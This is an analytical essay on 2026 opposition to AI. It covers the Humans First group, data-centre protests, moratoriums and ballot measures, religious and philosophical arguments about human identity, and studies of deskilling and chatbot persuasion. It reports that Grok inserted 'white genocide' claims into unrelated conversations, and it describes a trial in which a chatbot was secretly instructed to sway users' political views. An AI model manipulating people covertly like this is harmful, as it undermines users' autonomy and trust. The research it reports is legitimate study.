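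The director for the right was Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party movement of 2009 who later helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In April she became chair, and Humans First turned into a purely conservative organisation. Kremer said that liberals and conservatives talk to their supporters differently and that each side has to trust its own leaders. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties, left.

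Under Kremer the group concentrated on data centres. It called a national day of protest for 18 July 2026. In June, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* reported that rallies were planned in at least 13 places across Georgia, California, Texas, Florida and Virginia. More places joined later. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people protested in wildfire smoke and heavy rain against a data centre for the company CoreWeave. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, told Transformer that she had only learned that day about Kremer's part in the events of 6 January. Humans First afterwards announced a September bus tour against data centres, in the style of the Tea Party's tours.

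### Did AI safety donors build it?

Jordan Schachtel, a writer who favours building data centres, has accused Humans First of being "astroturf", a campaign that imitates a grassroots movement. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he points out that the two men who incorporated the group worked at the Center for AI Safety. The center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its grants go to work on AI risks. Schachtel also says that Humans First left its founders off its website and that most of the accounts on its early Instagram page belonged to staff of similar organisations.

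Much of this is true. The Center for AI Safety incubated Humans First and gave it a loan, which Kremer says it has not yet repaid. She would not say how large the loan was, and the group did not tell Transformer whether it had other funders. Transformer also has an interest here, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, as it discloses. But the connection was not a secret. When Spitfire News asked about money at the Manhattan town hall, an organiser said the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group.

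Kremer replies that nobody controls her. She says that until a couple of months earlier she had not known what effective altruism was, that she is "not for sale", and that Humans First will raise money to repay the loan. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* defends the group as an example of coalition-building, in which a few people worried about AI safety started an organisation to interest conservatives in the subject and then handed it over to them. The article also notes that the accusation was spread by Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, who both have a great deal of money in AI, and by David Sacks, a Trump adviser.

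Schachtel's evidence shows that people who fear catastrophe from AI founded Humans First and paid its first bills, which supporters are entitled to know. It doesn't support his further claims that the people at its protests are fake and that the donors planned to censor AI. Most of the protesters Transformer met in Kenilworth knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and Spaziani's neighbours had already been going to council meetings about CoreWeave. They would presumably carry on if Humans First closed.

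According to Waging Nonviolence, the Climate Emergency Fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into other groups that organise around data centres and AI, sometimes before they have a name. On the industry's side, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back a political fund called Leading the Future. One of its leaders has compared Kremer to the general who led the storming of the Bastille.

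### New York's two moratoriums

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, in the spring of 2026, but it never took effect. New York came next. In May its governor, Kathy Hochul, said she was not talking about "a flat-out moratorium", but the legislature passed a bill for one in early June, and Hochul announced her own on 14 July.

Hochul's executive order pauses new permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for one year, with exemptions for hospitals, research centres and educational institutions (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). During the year, the state is to study the effects of data centres and write rules requiring them to supply their own power. The pause in the legislature's bill would also last a year but would cover data centres of 20 megawatts or more, and the bill would require developers to get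 at least a third of their energy from renewable sources.

The technology industry prefers the moratorium now in force under Hochul's order to the one in the bill the legislature passed. *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) quotes the head of Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, calling Hochul's position "pretty moderate". The governor has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that she had not signed it by 2 December, when lawmakers and campaigners rallied to press her to do so.

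Hochul gave only practical reasons for the pause, citing utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty. She has also proposed that developers give local communities about $1 million in benefits for every megawatt of a data centre's capacity. She made the pause a central part of her re-election campaign, although only 2% of likely voters in an October Quinnipiac University poll said AI data centres mattered most to their choice for governor.

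By July, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay data centres, according to S&P Global. Six of those bills had failed, and a governor had vetoed another.

### The ballots of 3 November

The ballots of 3 November 2026 included 41 local measures on data centres. Voters approved 27 that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia. In Boulder City, Nevada, for example, voters refused to add data centres to the permitted uses of a piece of land. CNBC's description of the 41 measures as restrictions on data centres was therefore less exact. Ohio alone had 21 measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

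The measures that passed varied in strength. Five banned data centres completely, and twelve were partial bans, some of which applied only to large data centres. Three places in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures that passed or failed were not binding.

The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. About three-quarters of voters there rejected a proposal to limit large industrial developments such as data centres, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The article cites Fortune's count of 45 measures, not 41, but Harwood is the only exception in that count too.

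Voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41 local measures, including in places that usually vote for different parties. These places were not representative of the country, because a question normally reaches a local ballot when residents have collected signatures or officials expect a dispute, so people there already cared about data centres. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures earlier in the year. Three more measures were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

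### From water and noise to AI

Campaigners in the early disputes rarely mentioned AI, and when they did, it was mostly as a poor excuse for using so much water. Tania Rodríguez, who founded a water rights group in Chile, complained that data centres were taking local water so that people in richer countries could "draw funny pictures on AI". Some American organisers still make similar arguments. In June 2026 Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch, which supported New York's bill, told Engelfried that "no one wants to pay exponentially more for electricity".

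By then, other organisers were objecting to the AI being built in the data centres. When Kremer announced the July protests, she said they were against data centres "and the dangerous AI systems being built within them". Shortly before the protests, she said that "this technology could wipe us off the face of the planet". Yet Humans First advertised the rallies by listing more familiar dangers: secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise.

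The founders of Humans First began with the risks of AI and took up water and noise later, so the movement did not grow only out of local complaints. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, tested 11 arguments against AI in a randomised trial with 3,467 people, as Waging Nonviolence reports. Arguments about the environment did most to make people willing to act, and the risk of human extinction came last. An organiser who is mainly afraid of extinction therefore has a good tactical reason to talk about water. This also makes it harder to tell from a campaign's leaflets what its organisers care about most.

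Protests about AI itself have also become more common. Opponents of AI marched in London on 28 February 2026, and Stop Dirty Data Centres called two days of action across Europe for 6 and 7 November, just after the American votes. The most ambitious plan so far comes from Down With Data Centers, an alliance of activists, technology workers and trade unionists, which has called for protests at data centres around the world on 23 and 24 January 2027. By mid-November it claimed to have support in nineteen countries.

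The alliance calls data centres "the central nervous system of the entire AI project". It objects first to the technologies they make possible, which it says companies are developing to destroy millions of jobs, keep everyone under surveillance, automate weapons and spread disinformation. It then lists water, energy and climate as "the consequences for allowing Big Tech’s plan for AI to come true". In *Down With Data Centers* (2026), a Common Dreams article of 5 December, the organisers wrote that they wanted to stop the industry before its tools reached "every classroom, and every household".

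These are the words of organisers, and many of the people who vote with them may care more about their utility bills. The difference affects what a government could offer to end the dispute. Hochul's terms, under which a data centre would bring its own power and pay the town $50 million, might satisfy a resident worried about her bills, but would not satisfy the organisers of the January protests, who don't want the data centre to run at all.

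## The argument that AI threatens human identity

A data centre could bring its own power, use no drinking water and pay the town well, and it would still run AI that writes people's letters, teaches their children and keeps them company. Some opponents object to exactly that. They think AI threatens human identity, and their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Some activities, such as judging, creating, caring and worshipping, are part of what a person is and not just ways of getting a result.
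2. AI imitates these activities, and companies sell the imitation as a replacement.
3. People who live among such replacements come to see themselves as inferior machines.
4. Someone who sees herself that way, or who gives up the activities, has lost something of worth even if nobody is poorer.

If all four are true, AI could do serious harm even in a society where everyone had plenty. This harm would differ from a loss of autonomy. The woman in the messages case might know her own mind and be able to take the job back tomorrow, yet still have given up part of caring for her friend.

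Joe Allen and Pope Leo XIV have each made the argument in full. Both base it on belief in God, but they differ on where the danger lies.

### Joe Allen on transhumanism as a religion

Allen worked for about 15 years as a rigger, hanging lights and loudspeakers above concert stages, and earned a master's degree at Boston University on the science of religion. The concerts seem to have shaped his thinking as much as the degree did. On a 2023 podcast for The Federalist, he described crowds so hypnotised by the show that they moved like insects. He thought better content would not have solved the problem, because the show itself trained people to watch passively and they took the habit home.

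In his 2023 book *Dark Aeon*, Allen calls transhumanism "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and says that at present it consists of billions of people using smartphones. He gave Blaze Media a narrower definition, a quest to get "beyond the human" through science and technology. The difference matters because most smartphone owners have no wish to go beyond the human. They might still end up there unintentionally, but then it is odd to call them followers of an ideology.

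The book's subtitle is *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, and Allen told the interview show Hearts of Oak (2023) that he meant the "war" in two ways. The first is that transhumanists attack "the very identity of human being" when they treat it as something to surpass. The second is that some of them predict that machines will dominate people or wipe them out. Only the first belongs to the argument here, since people could lose their sense of what they are without any machine getting out of control.

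The clearest statement of the religious part of this argument is Allen's *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever* (The American Spectator, 2024). He says traditional religions place minds such as God, angels or buddhas above the human one. As those religions fade in rich countries, people who feel their absence know of no intelligence higher than the human brain, and AI seems to offer one they can talk to. He expects them to bring it their deepest questions and to form cults around it, which could grow into full religions. Anyone who refused to join would then live under a "cyborg theocracy". Allen considers this worship idolatry because he believes God exists, and he adds that the new idols can speak, unlike ancient statues.

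He easily finds technologists who talk this way. Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to speed up AI, called the movement a "meta-religion". Elon Musk has compared unchecked AI to creating a "digital God", according to The Irish Times (2025). A few real congregations also exist. The engineer Anthony Levandowski reopened his AI church, Way of the Future, in 2023, and VoegelinView reports his claim that several thousand people wanted "a spiritual connection with AI" through it.

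Several thousand people is very few, though, and much of the talk of AI as a god is metaphor. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls AI's abilities "godlike", he is describing how powerful they are, and he has spent years warning people about them. Allen replies that it hardly matters whether the average consumer believes any of it, since the people selling the technology do. That may be right about the sellers, but if the customers don't believe, AI has not become their religion, which leaves Allen with only a complaint about the influence of some rich believers.

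"Rival" is also too simple a description. Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor who chairs the Christian Transhumanist Association, told the bioethics news site BioEdge that AI can take part in "Christ's redemptive purposes". Transhumanists also count the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin among their forerunners. He expected human minds to unite and finally merge with God. According to an essay from the Oxford Martin School, he believed the biblical resurrection would happen this way. Allen could call both men heretics, but the dispute would still be between Christians.

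Allen doubts that AI will be as superhuman as its makers promise, and told Blaze Media that "god-like" AI was probably a sales pitch. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, because people can make an idol of something that isn't a god. It also makes his position easier to defend than Kingsnorth's suspicion that a real spirit may be behind AI.

### The Dallas sermon and the Lonsdale debate

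In March 2026 Allen told several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas that AI "uses you" and that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with the "religion of AI". Gold describes one of Allen's slides, which put the faces of AI executives on the tentacles of a monster from an H. P. Lovecraft story.

Allen returned to Dallas on 9 September to debate Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded Palantir, which makes software that governments use for surveillance. According to Smith's *AI loses a Dallas debate* (2026), Allen talked about children "deranged" by technology, AI teachers and relationships that were becoming "more and more synthetic". Lonsdale replied that AI belonged to an American tradition of growth through new technology, along with the railways and the Boeing 747. He also suggested that Chinese "psyops" were behind the complaints. Allen pointed out that this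 claim rested partly on a report about 200 accounts that few people had seen.

Smith thought Allen dominated the debate, but Lonsdale's railway comparison deserves more credit than it seems to have got, because people once made the identity argument about railways too. In 1849 the art critic John Ruskin complained that the train turned a traveller into "a living parcel", and hardly anyone now feels diminished by taking one. The comparison fails in another respect, because a train replaces walking and riding, which few people thought central to being human, and passengers don't mistake it for a friend or a teacher.

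Allen also called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants", a phrase that Gizmodo criticised as an attempt to fit opposition to AI into President Trump's hostility to immigrants. The phrase reflected a view he had already given in the Hearts of Oak interview, where he described the border between human and machine as the last in a series, after those between nations, races and sexes. Many opponents of AI would reject that history, but they can still accept the argument about identity, since none of its four premises is about nations, races or sexes.

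### Pope Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo's first encyclical, a letter that sets out Catholic teaching, appeared in May 2026 and is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He discusses the "technocratic paradigm", a term Pope Francis made prominent in *Laudato Si'* (2015) for the habit of treating everything, including people, as material to measure, control and improve. Leo compares the result to the Tower of Babel. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Creative Good (2026), he objects to the idea that a single language, "even a digital one", can turn everything about a person into "data and performance".

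A care home can show how this leads to replacement. Suppose the managers measure companionship by the minutes residents spend in conversation. A chatbot will then outperform any nurse, because it never has to leave to see the next patient. This can happen even if nobody in the home despises nurses, because the managers chose a measure that leaves out whether a person was there.

Leo's warning about simulated relationships concerns what the measure leaves out. The Vatican had already made the point in *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on AI, which says that people are made for authentic relationships and that AI "can only simulate them". The note warns in particular that children who learn from chatbots may come to see their teachers as dispensers of information. This version of the third premise is more specific and more believable, because it requires only that a child start judging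 people by what a machine does well, not that she decide she is a machine.

Leo argues against transhumanism that limits are part of being human. His reasoning seems to be that people need one another because they are weak, get ill and die, so someone who sees these limits only as design flaws will also misunderstand love. But the Catholic Church runs thousands of hospitals and doesn't oppose vaccines or spectacles. The argument therefore needs a further principle to settle which limits people should accept, and to distinguish spectacles, which almost everyone accepts, from a life of 300 years, on which there is little agreement.

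Leo is not pessimistic about technology in general. In paragraph 110 he writes that to "disarm" AI is not to reject technology, which suggests that he wants to remove what makes AI dangerous and keep some of it. The political writer Yuval Levin, whom Creative Good also quotes, praised Leo's use of Babel but wished the pope had said "much more" about idolatry. Allen puts idolatry at the centre, whereas for Leo the main danger is what people do to each other when they forget what a person is, which can happen even among people who worship nothing.

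Catholic teaching also contains a defence that Allen's version lacks. *Antiqua et Nova* states that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, because it comes from being made in God's image. On this view AI can't lower anyone's worth, however well it performs. It can only lead people to misjudge it, which would still do great damage.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

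His reason is mostly about liability, not souls, and many lawyers share it. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it, so a legal person needn't be conscious or human. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, so that people harmed by robots could collect damages. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that year that owners would use such a status to avoid liability. If the robot is liable but owns nothing, the victim can't collect damages and the manufacturer doesn't have to pay them. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood.

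There are two quite different arguments on the other side. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose from a conflict with people. This argument doesn't depend on AI being able to feel anything. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues addressed moral status instead. They saw a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious, and asked companies to prepare for it.

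The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are (Christian Daily International, *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, 2026). Nobody has a test that would settle the matter. Leo's objection doesn't depend on the answer, since a company could shift blame onto a conscious machine as easily as onto an unconscious one. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, his objection would be a reason to keep their owners liable, but not to ignore the systems' interests.

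### Are these activities part of what a person is?

Taken literally, the first premise is false or at least dangerous. A newborn doesn't judge or create, and someone with severe dementia may do neither, but both are people. The premise is much more plausible as a claim about what a good human life contains. The argument is then about how well people live, not whether they remain human, which is less dramatic but still important.

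The four activities also differ in how much it matters who does them. A patient wants a correct diagnosis, so if a machine judges better, she has a good reason to prefer it. When a man wants his daughter to visit, it matters that the visitor is her. Creation is somewhere in between. People buy most music without caring who played the bass, but a parent keeps a child's drawing because the child made it.

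Believers disagree about whether worship can be delegated, though it seems the clearest case of something that cannot. Tibetan Buddhists have long used wind and water to turn prayer wheels. In January 2023 Rabbi Joshua Franklin read his congregation a sermon that ChatGPT had written, and his listeners took it for the work of a famous rabbi. *The Christian Century* reported on chatbots serving Episcopalians, Baptists, Catholics and Orthodox Christians. Its writer accepted that churches could find good uses for AI, but asked how far such tasks are part of being human. A machine can supply the text of a sermon, but part of a sermon may be a person standing up to say what she believes.

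Some companies openly sell AI as a replacement for people. In 2024 the start-up Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". The next year the company Friend spent more than $1 million advertising a wearable AI companion in the New York subway, where passengers wrote objections on the posters. Most AI companies, however, advertise their products as assistants, and whether a product assists people or replaces them can depend on the customer.

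### Do people come to see themselves as inferior machines?

In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders described visiting an exhibition of machinery in California with a friend, who grew quiet and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of how clumsy they were compared with the machines. Anders called this "Promethean shame", the shame of having been born rather than manufactured.

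In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed when psychiatrists proposed that a computer might treat several hundred patients an hour. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he asked how a psychiatrist could suggest this unless the psychiatrist already saw himself as a kind of information processor. If Weizenbaum was right, these psychiatrists had a low opinion of human beings before ELIZA existed, and the program only made it easier to act on that opinion.

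AI had this effect on Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history. He lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, explaining that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

Most people may react differently. In *The AI Effect*, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) had some participants read about advances in AI and then asked which attributes were essential to being human. These participants rated distinctively human attributes, such as having a personality or a moral sense, as more essential than other participants did. The news seems to have made them surer of what set people apart from machines. This is evidence against the third premise, though not very strong, because reading an article is unlike living with chatbots for ten years. People who base their identity on what machines can't yet do also make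 it fragile, because they will have to revise it each time machines improve.

### Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity

Transhumanists reject the fourth premise, at least as a general rule. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave the standard reply in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He was answering critics who feared that people would degrade themselves by using technology to live much longer or think much better.

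Bostrom separates two meanings of dignity. It can mean moral status, a right to basic respect that every person has, or a quality of nobility or excellence that people have in different degrees. He sees no reason why enhanced people would lose either. Cancer, malaria and dementia are natural too, so being natural doesn't show that a trait is worth keeping. He adds that a hunter-gatherer would find modern people, with their cities, supermarkets and writing, strange enough to be posthuman already, yet these changes have not degraded them or taken away their moral status.

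This reply works well against the claim that human nature is fixed, and it challenges Leo's point about limits. It is much weaker against the rest of the argument, because Bostrom is defending people who become more capable, and the woman who has stopped writing to her friends has not enhanced herself. Bostrom allows for this complaint when he says that *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society of contented, stunted people, is not a story about enhancement, since its rulers use technology to cripple their subjects' minds. A transhumanist could therefore oppose much consumer AI on transhumanist grounds.

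### Clark's reply that minds include tools

Andy Clark, a British philosopher, objects to the idea that technology invades a pure human self from outside. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is part of his mind. For this to hold, they said, the notebook must always be at hand, and Otto must consult it easily and trust it without further checking.

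Clark later called people "natural-born cyborgs", and Allen partly agrees. Allen told Hearts of Oak that the internet had become "a secondary piece of our cognition", and he described a cyborg as a two-way control system, in which the person directs the machine and the machine affects the person. Both accept that tools can become part of people, but Allen regards this as an invasion, while Clark considers it an old human talent. Their main disagreement is over who controls the tools.

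On that question, Otto's notebook is a misleading comparison for a chatbot. He wrote it himself, and nobody else edits it. A company trains the chatbot, can change it without telling its users, and may earn more if they use it longer. Clark recognises some of this in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that people need better habits for deciding what to trust. His theory also strengthens the critics' complaint, because if a chatbot is part of its user's mind, a company that alters it for its own benefit is interfering with that mind. Whether chatbots weaken their users' judgment is an empirical question that belongs with the argument about autonomy.

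### Writing, photography and chess

Critics have predicted this kind of loss before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. Allen told The Federalist that when people compare AI to the printing press, he agrees and reminds them that the press set off wars and upheaval. That is a fair reply to anyone who says new technology does no harm, but it gives little support to the claim about identity, because people continued to think, argue and pray after the upheaval.

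The activities survived partly by changing. Photography took most of the trade in miniature portraits within a generation, but painters went on painting, and many became less interested in exact likeness. Writing did destroy a skill, however. In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Albert Lord described Yugoslav singers who could compose an epic of thousands of lines as they performed it. He found that singers lost this ability when they came to think of a song as a fixed text. Literature as a whole gained far more from writing than it lost, but a singer who cared about that art would have been right to say it was dying.

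Chess is the optimists' best example. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the game is more popular now than it was then. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that the players' decisions became better and more original after superhuman programs arrived.

"You can always do it yourself" is a good reply about chess but a poor one about letters of condolence. Tournament officials ban computer assistance, and chess websites close the accounts of people who use it, so a player can be fairly sure that she is facing a person. Nobody does this for letters. A woman who still writes every word herself may find that her friend assumes a machine wrote it. He then gets less comfort from the letter, and she has lost something because other people's habits changed, though hers did not.

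### The argument without God

Allen's version depends heavily on his theology. Without God there is no true worship for AI to displace, and "idol" becomes a word for something people trust too much. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain who doesn't believe in any god, gives a secular version in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation among AI enthusiasts. The resemblance is a good reason to distrust the enthusiasts' predictions, but it doesn't show that anybody's identity is in danger. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin offered another secular version in a 2023 passage quoted by Willison (2023). They asked what life would be like once nonhuman intelligence shaped a large share of people's stories, melodies and laws while exploiting their weaknesses. They mostly fear manipulation, so their argument is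 closer to the one about autonomy.

An unbeliever can accept more of Leo's version. She would reject the idea that people have worth because God made them in his image, but she can believe in equal human worth on other grounds, as Kant did. She can also agree that a simulated friend is no substitute for a real one, provided that nobody is behind the simulation, though that could turn out to be false. It is harder for her to defend the claim that people should accept their limits, because she doesn't believe in a creator to thank for them.

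The secular argument that remains is narrower than either man's. Some things are valuable partly because a particular person does them, and people can lose these things by delegating many small tasks, even if each decision seemed sensible. The argument is strongest for care and weakest for judgment, where a correct answer usually matters more than its source. It gives the woman in the messages case a reason to write to her friend herself, and it may give a school a reason to keep AI out of some lessons. It gives a town much less reason to refuse a data centre, because the same data centre may run both a companion chatbot and a weather forecast.

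## The argument that reliance on AI weakens personal autonomy

The argument about personal autonomy is that people who rely on AI for much of their thinking gradually become less autonomous, and that this is a loss even if the AI's help is good. The woman in the messages case, who lets an AI assistant write to her sister and her grieving friend, may still know exactly what she thinks of them both, but on this view she might stop knowing if she relied on AI for much of her thinking.

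Reliance on AI could weaken a person's autonomy in three ways, and the evidence for them differs a lot. She could lose an ability because she no longer uses it. An AI system could change her beliefs by arguing with her or flattering her. Or she could hand it choices that depend on her values, and end up living by values that aren't hers. Deskilling threatens her competence, while persuasion, flattery and handing over choices mostly threaten the authenticity of what she wants.

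### Krook's case for a slow loss

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose their autonomy to AI without any accident or rebellion by the machines. He makes four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and no reward can adequately compensate them for losing it.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand it more and more decisions, until it is illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
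4. Institutions will come to prefer the machines' decisions and will resist human ones.

Krook supposes that the AI is perfectly aligned and always acts in people's interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over a person's money and life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and kept touring and performing complicated dance routines while her father controlled her finances and daily schedule. In another of his examples, a self-driving car refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet.

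One objection is that handing over decisions is often good. Krook reports that insurers received 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers. He doesn't dispute the gain in safety, but asks where people would stop handing over decisions, since the same reasoning applies to medicine, careers and marriage. He answers the claim that people would be happy with this arrangement by pointing out that American slaveholders said the same of the people they owned.

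Both analogies leave out that someone who takes a chatbot's advice can ignore it later. A slaveholder, by contrast, could use force, and a court imposed the conservatorship on Spears, who asked the court to end it. Krook's fourth assumption is meant to address this difference, but his main support for it is the conservatorship analogy itself.

The first and third assumptions are also in tension. If no reward can make up for lost autonomy, then making one's own decisions is not illogical, even if the results are worse. Krook could reply that people will give up autonomy anyway, because they are tired and each decision seems too small to matter. That is a prediction about behaviour, and researchers have begun to test parts of it.

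### Deskilling: colonoscopies and fractions

People keep most skills by practising them. If they let an AI system do a task instead, they become worse at doing it alone and have more reason to ask for help next time. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on assistive robots, describes a similar process in which too much help leads to lost confidence, learned helplessness and fading skills. This can happen without coercion, and developers can easily miss it because a user who makes less effort and returns more often looks like a satisfied customer.

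The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland, where experienced doctors had started using software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after it was introduced. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. It also points out that the study covered only 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors and was not randomised. A change in the mix of patients, or even the season, could explain some of the fall.

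A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using detection software. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
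|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The researchers had expected the doctors to learn from it and keep the improvement. But after allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than before.

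The two studies may conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline, since its margin of error for experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in those odds, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors in Norway also did 25 or fewer procedures after losing the software. Deskilling among these specialists is possible, but nobody has established it yet.

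*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%, although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

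That gap was probably larger than the true effect. The researchers had dropped participants who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass this check by asking it for the answers. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

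How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second trial, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this doesn't show that asking for hints protected them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern in two further studies, with the same caution about cause. In those studies, people who kept thinking while the AI helped them did better alone afterwards.

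Copying answers for fifteen minutes makes people slightly worse at fractions for the next few minutes. This doesn't show that they have lost any autonomy, since people can run their own lives without being able to subtract fractions. The finding about giving up would matter more, because persistence is useful for nearly everything a person might decide to do. But it is the weaker of the two findings, and the trials can't show how long the effect lasts.

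### Political persuasion by chatbots

People who judge for themselves often change their minds because somebody gave them a good argument, so persuasion doesn't in itself reduce autonomy. It threatens a person's autonomy only when she would reject the influence if she understood it, a test that roughly follows Dworkin's condition of procedural independence. A hidden instruction to push users toward a policy is a clear example of such influence. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

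Chatbots are good at persuading people in conversations about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which draws on 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, found that leading AI models changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did, including professional canvassers.

AI models can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to persuade some of them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

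The chatbot changed opinions most when it filled the conversation with facts, but that approach was the least effective at getting people to sign petitions. The models mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause, while the signatures they gained came mainly from existing supporters. This makes the result less alarming for autonomy than the size of the effect suggests, because someone who already wanted nuclear disarmament and then signed a petition for it has acted on her own values. However, people can't count on noticing a change in their opinions when a chatbot has influenced what they do.

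All these participants had a political conversation because the researchers arranged one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to using it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

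| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

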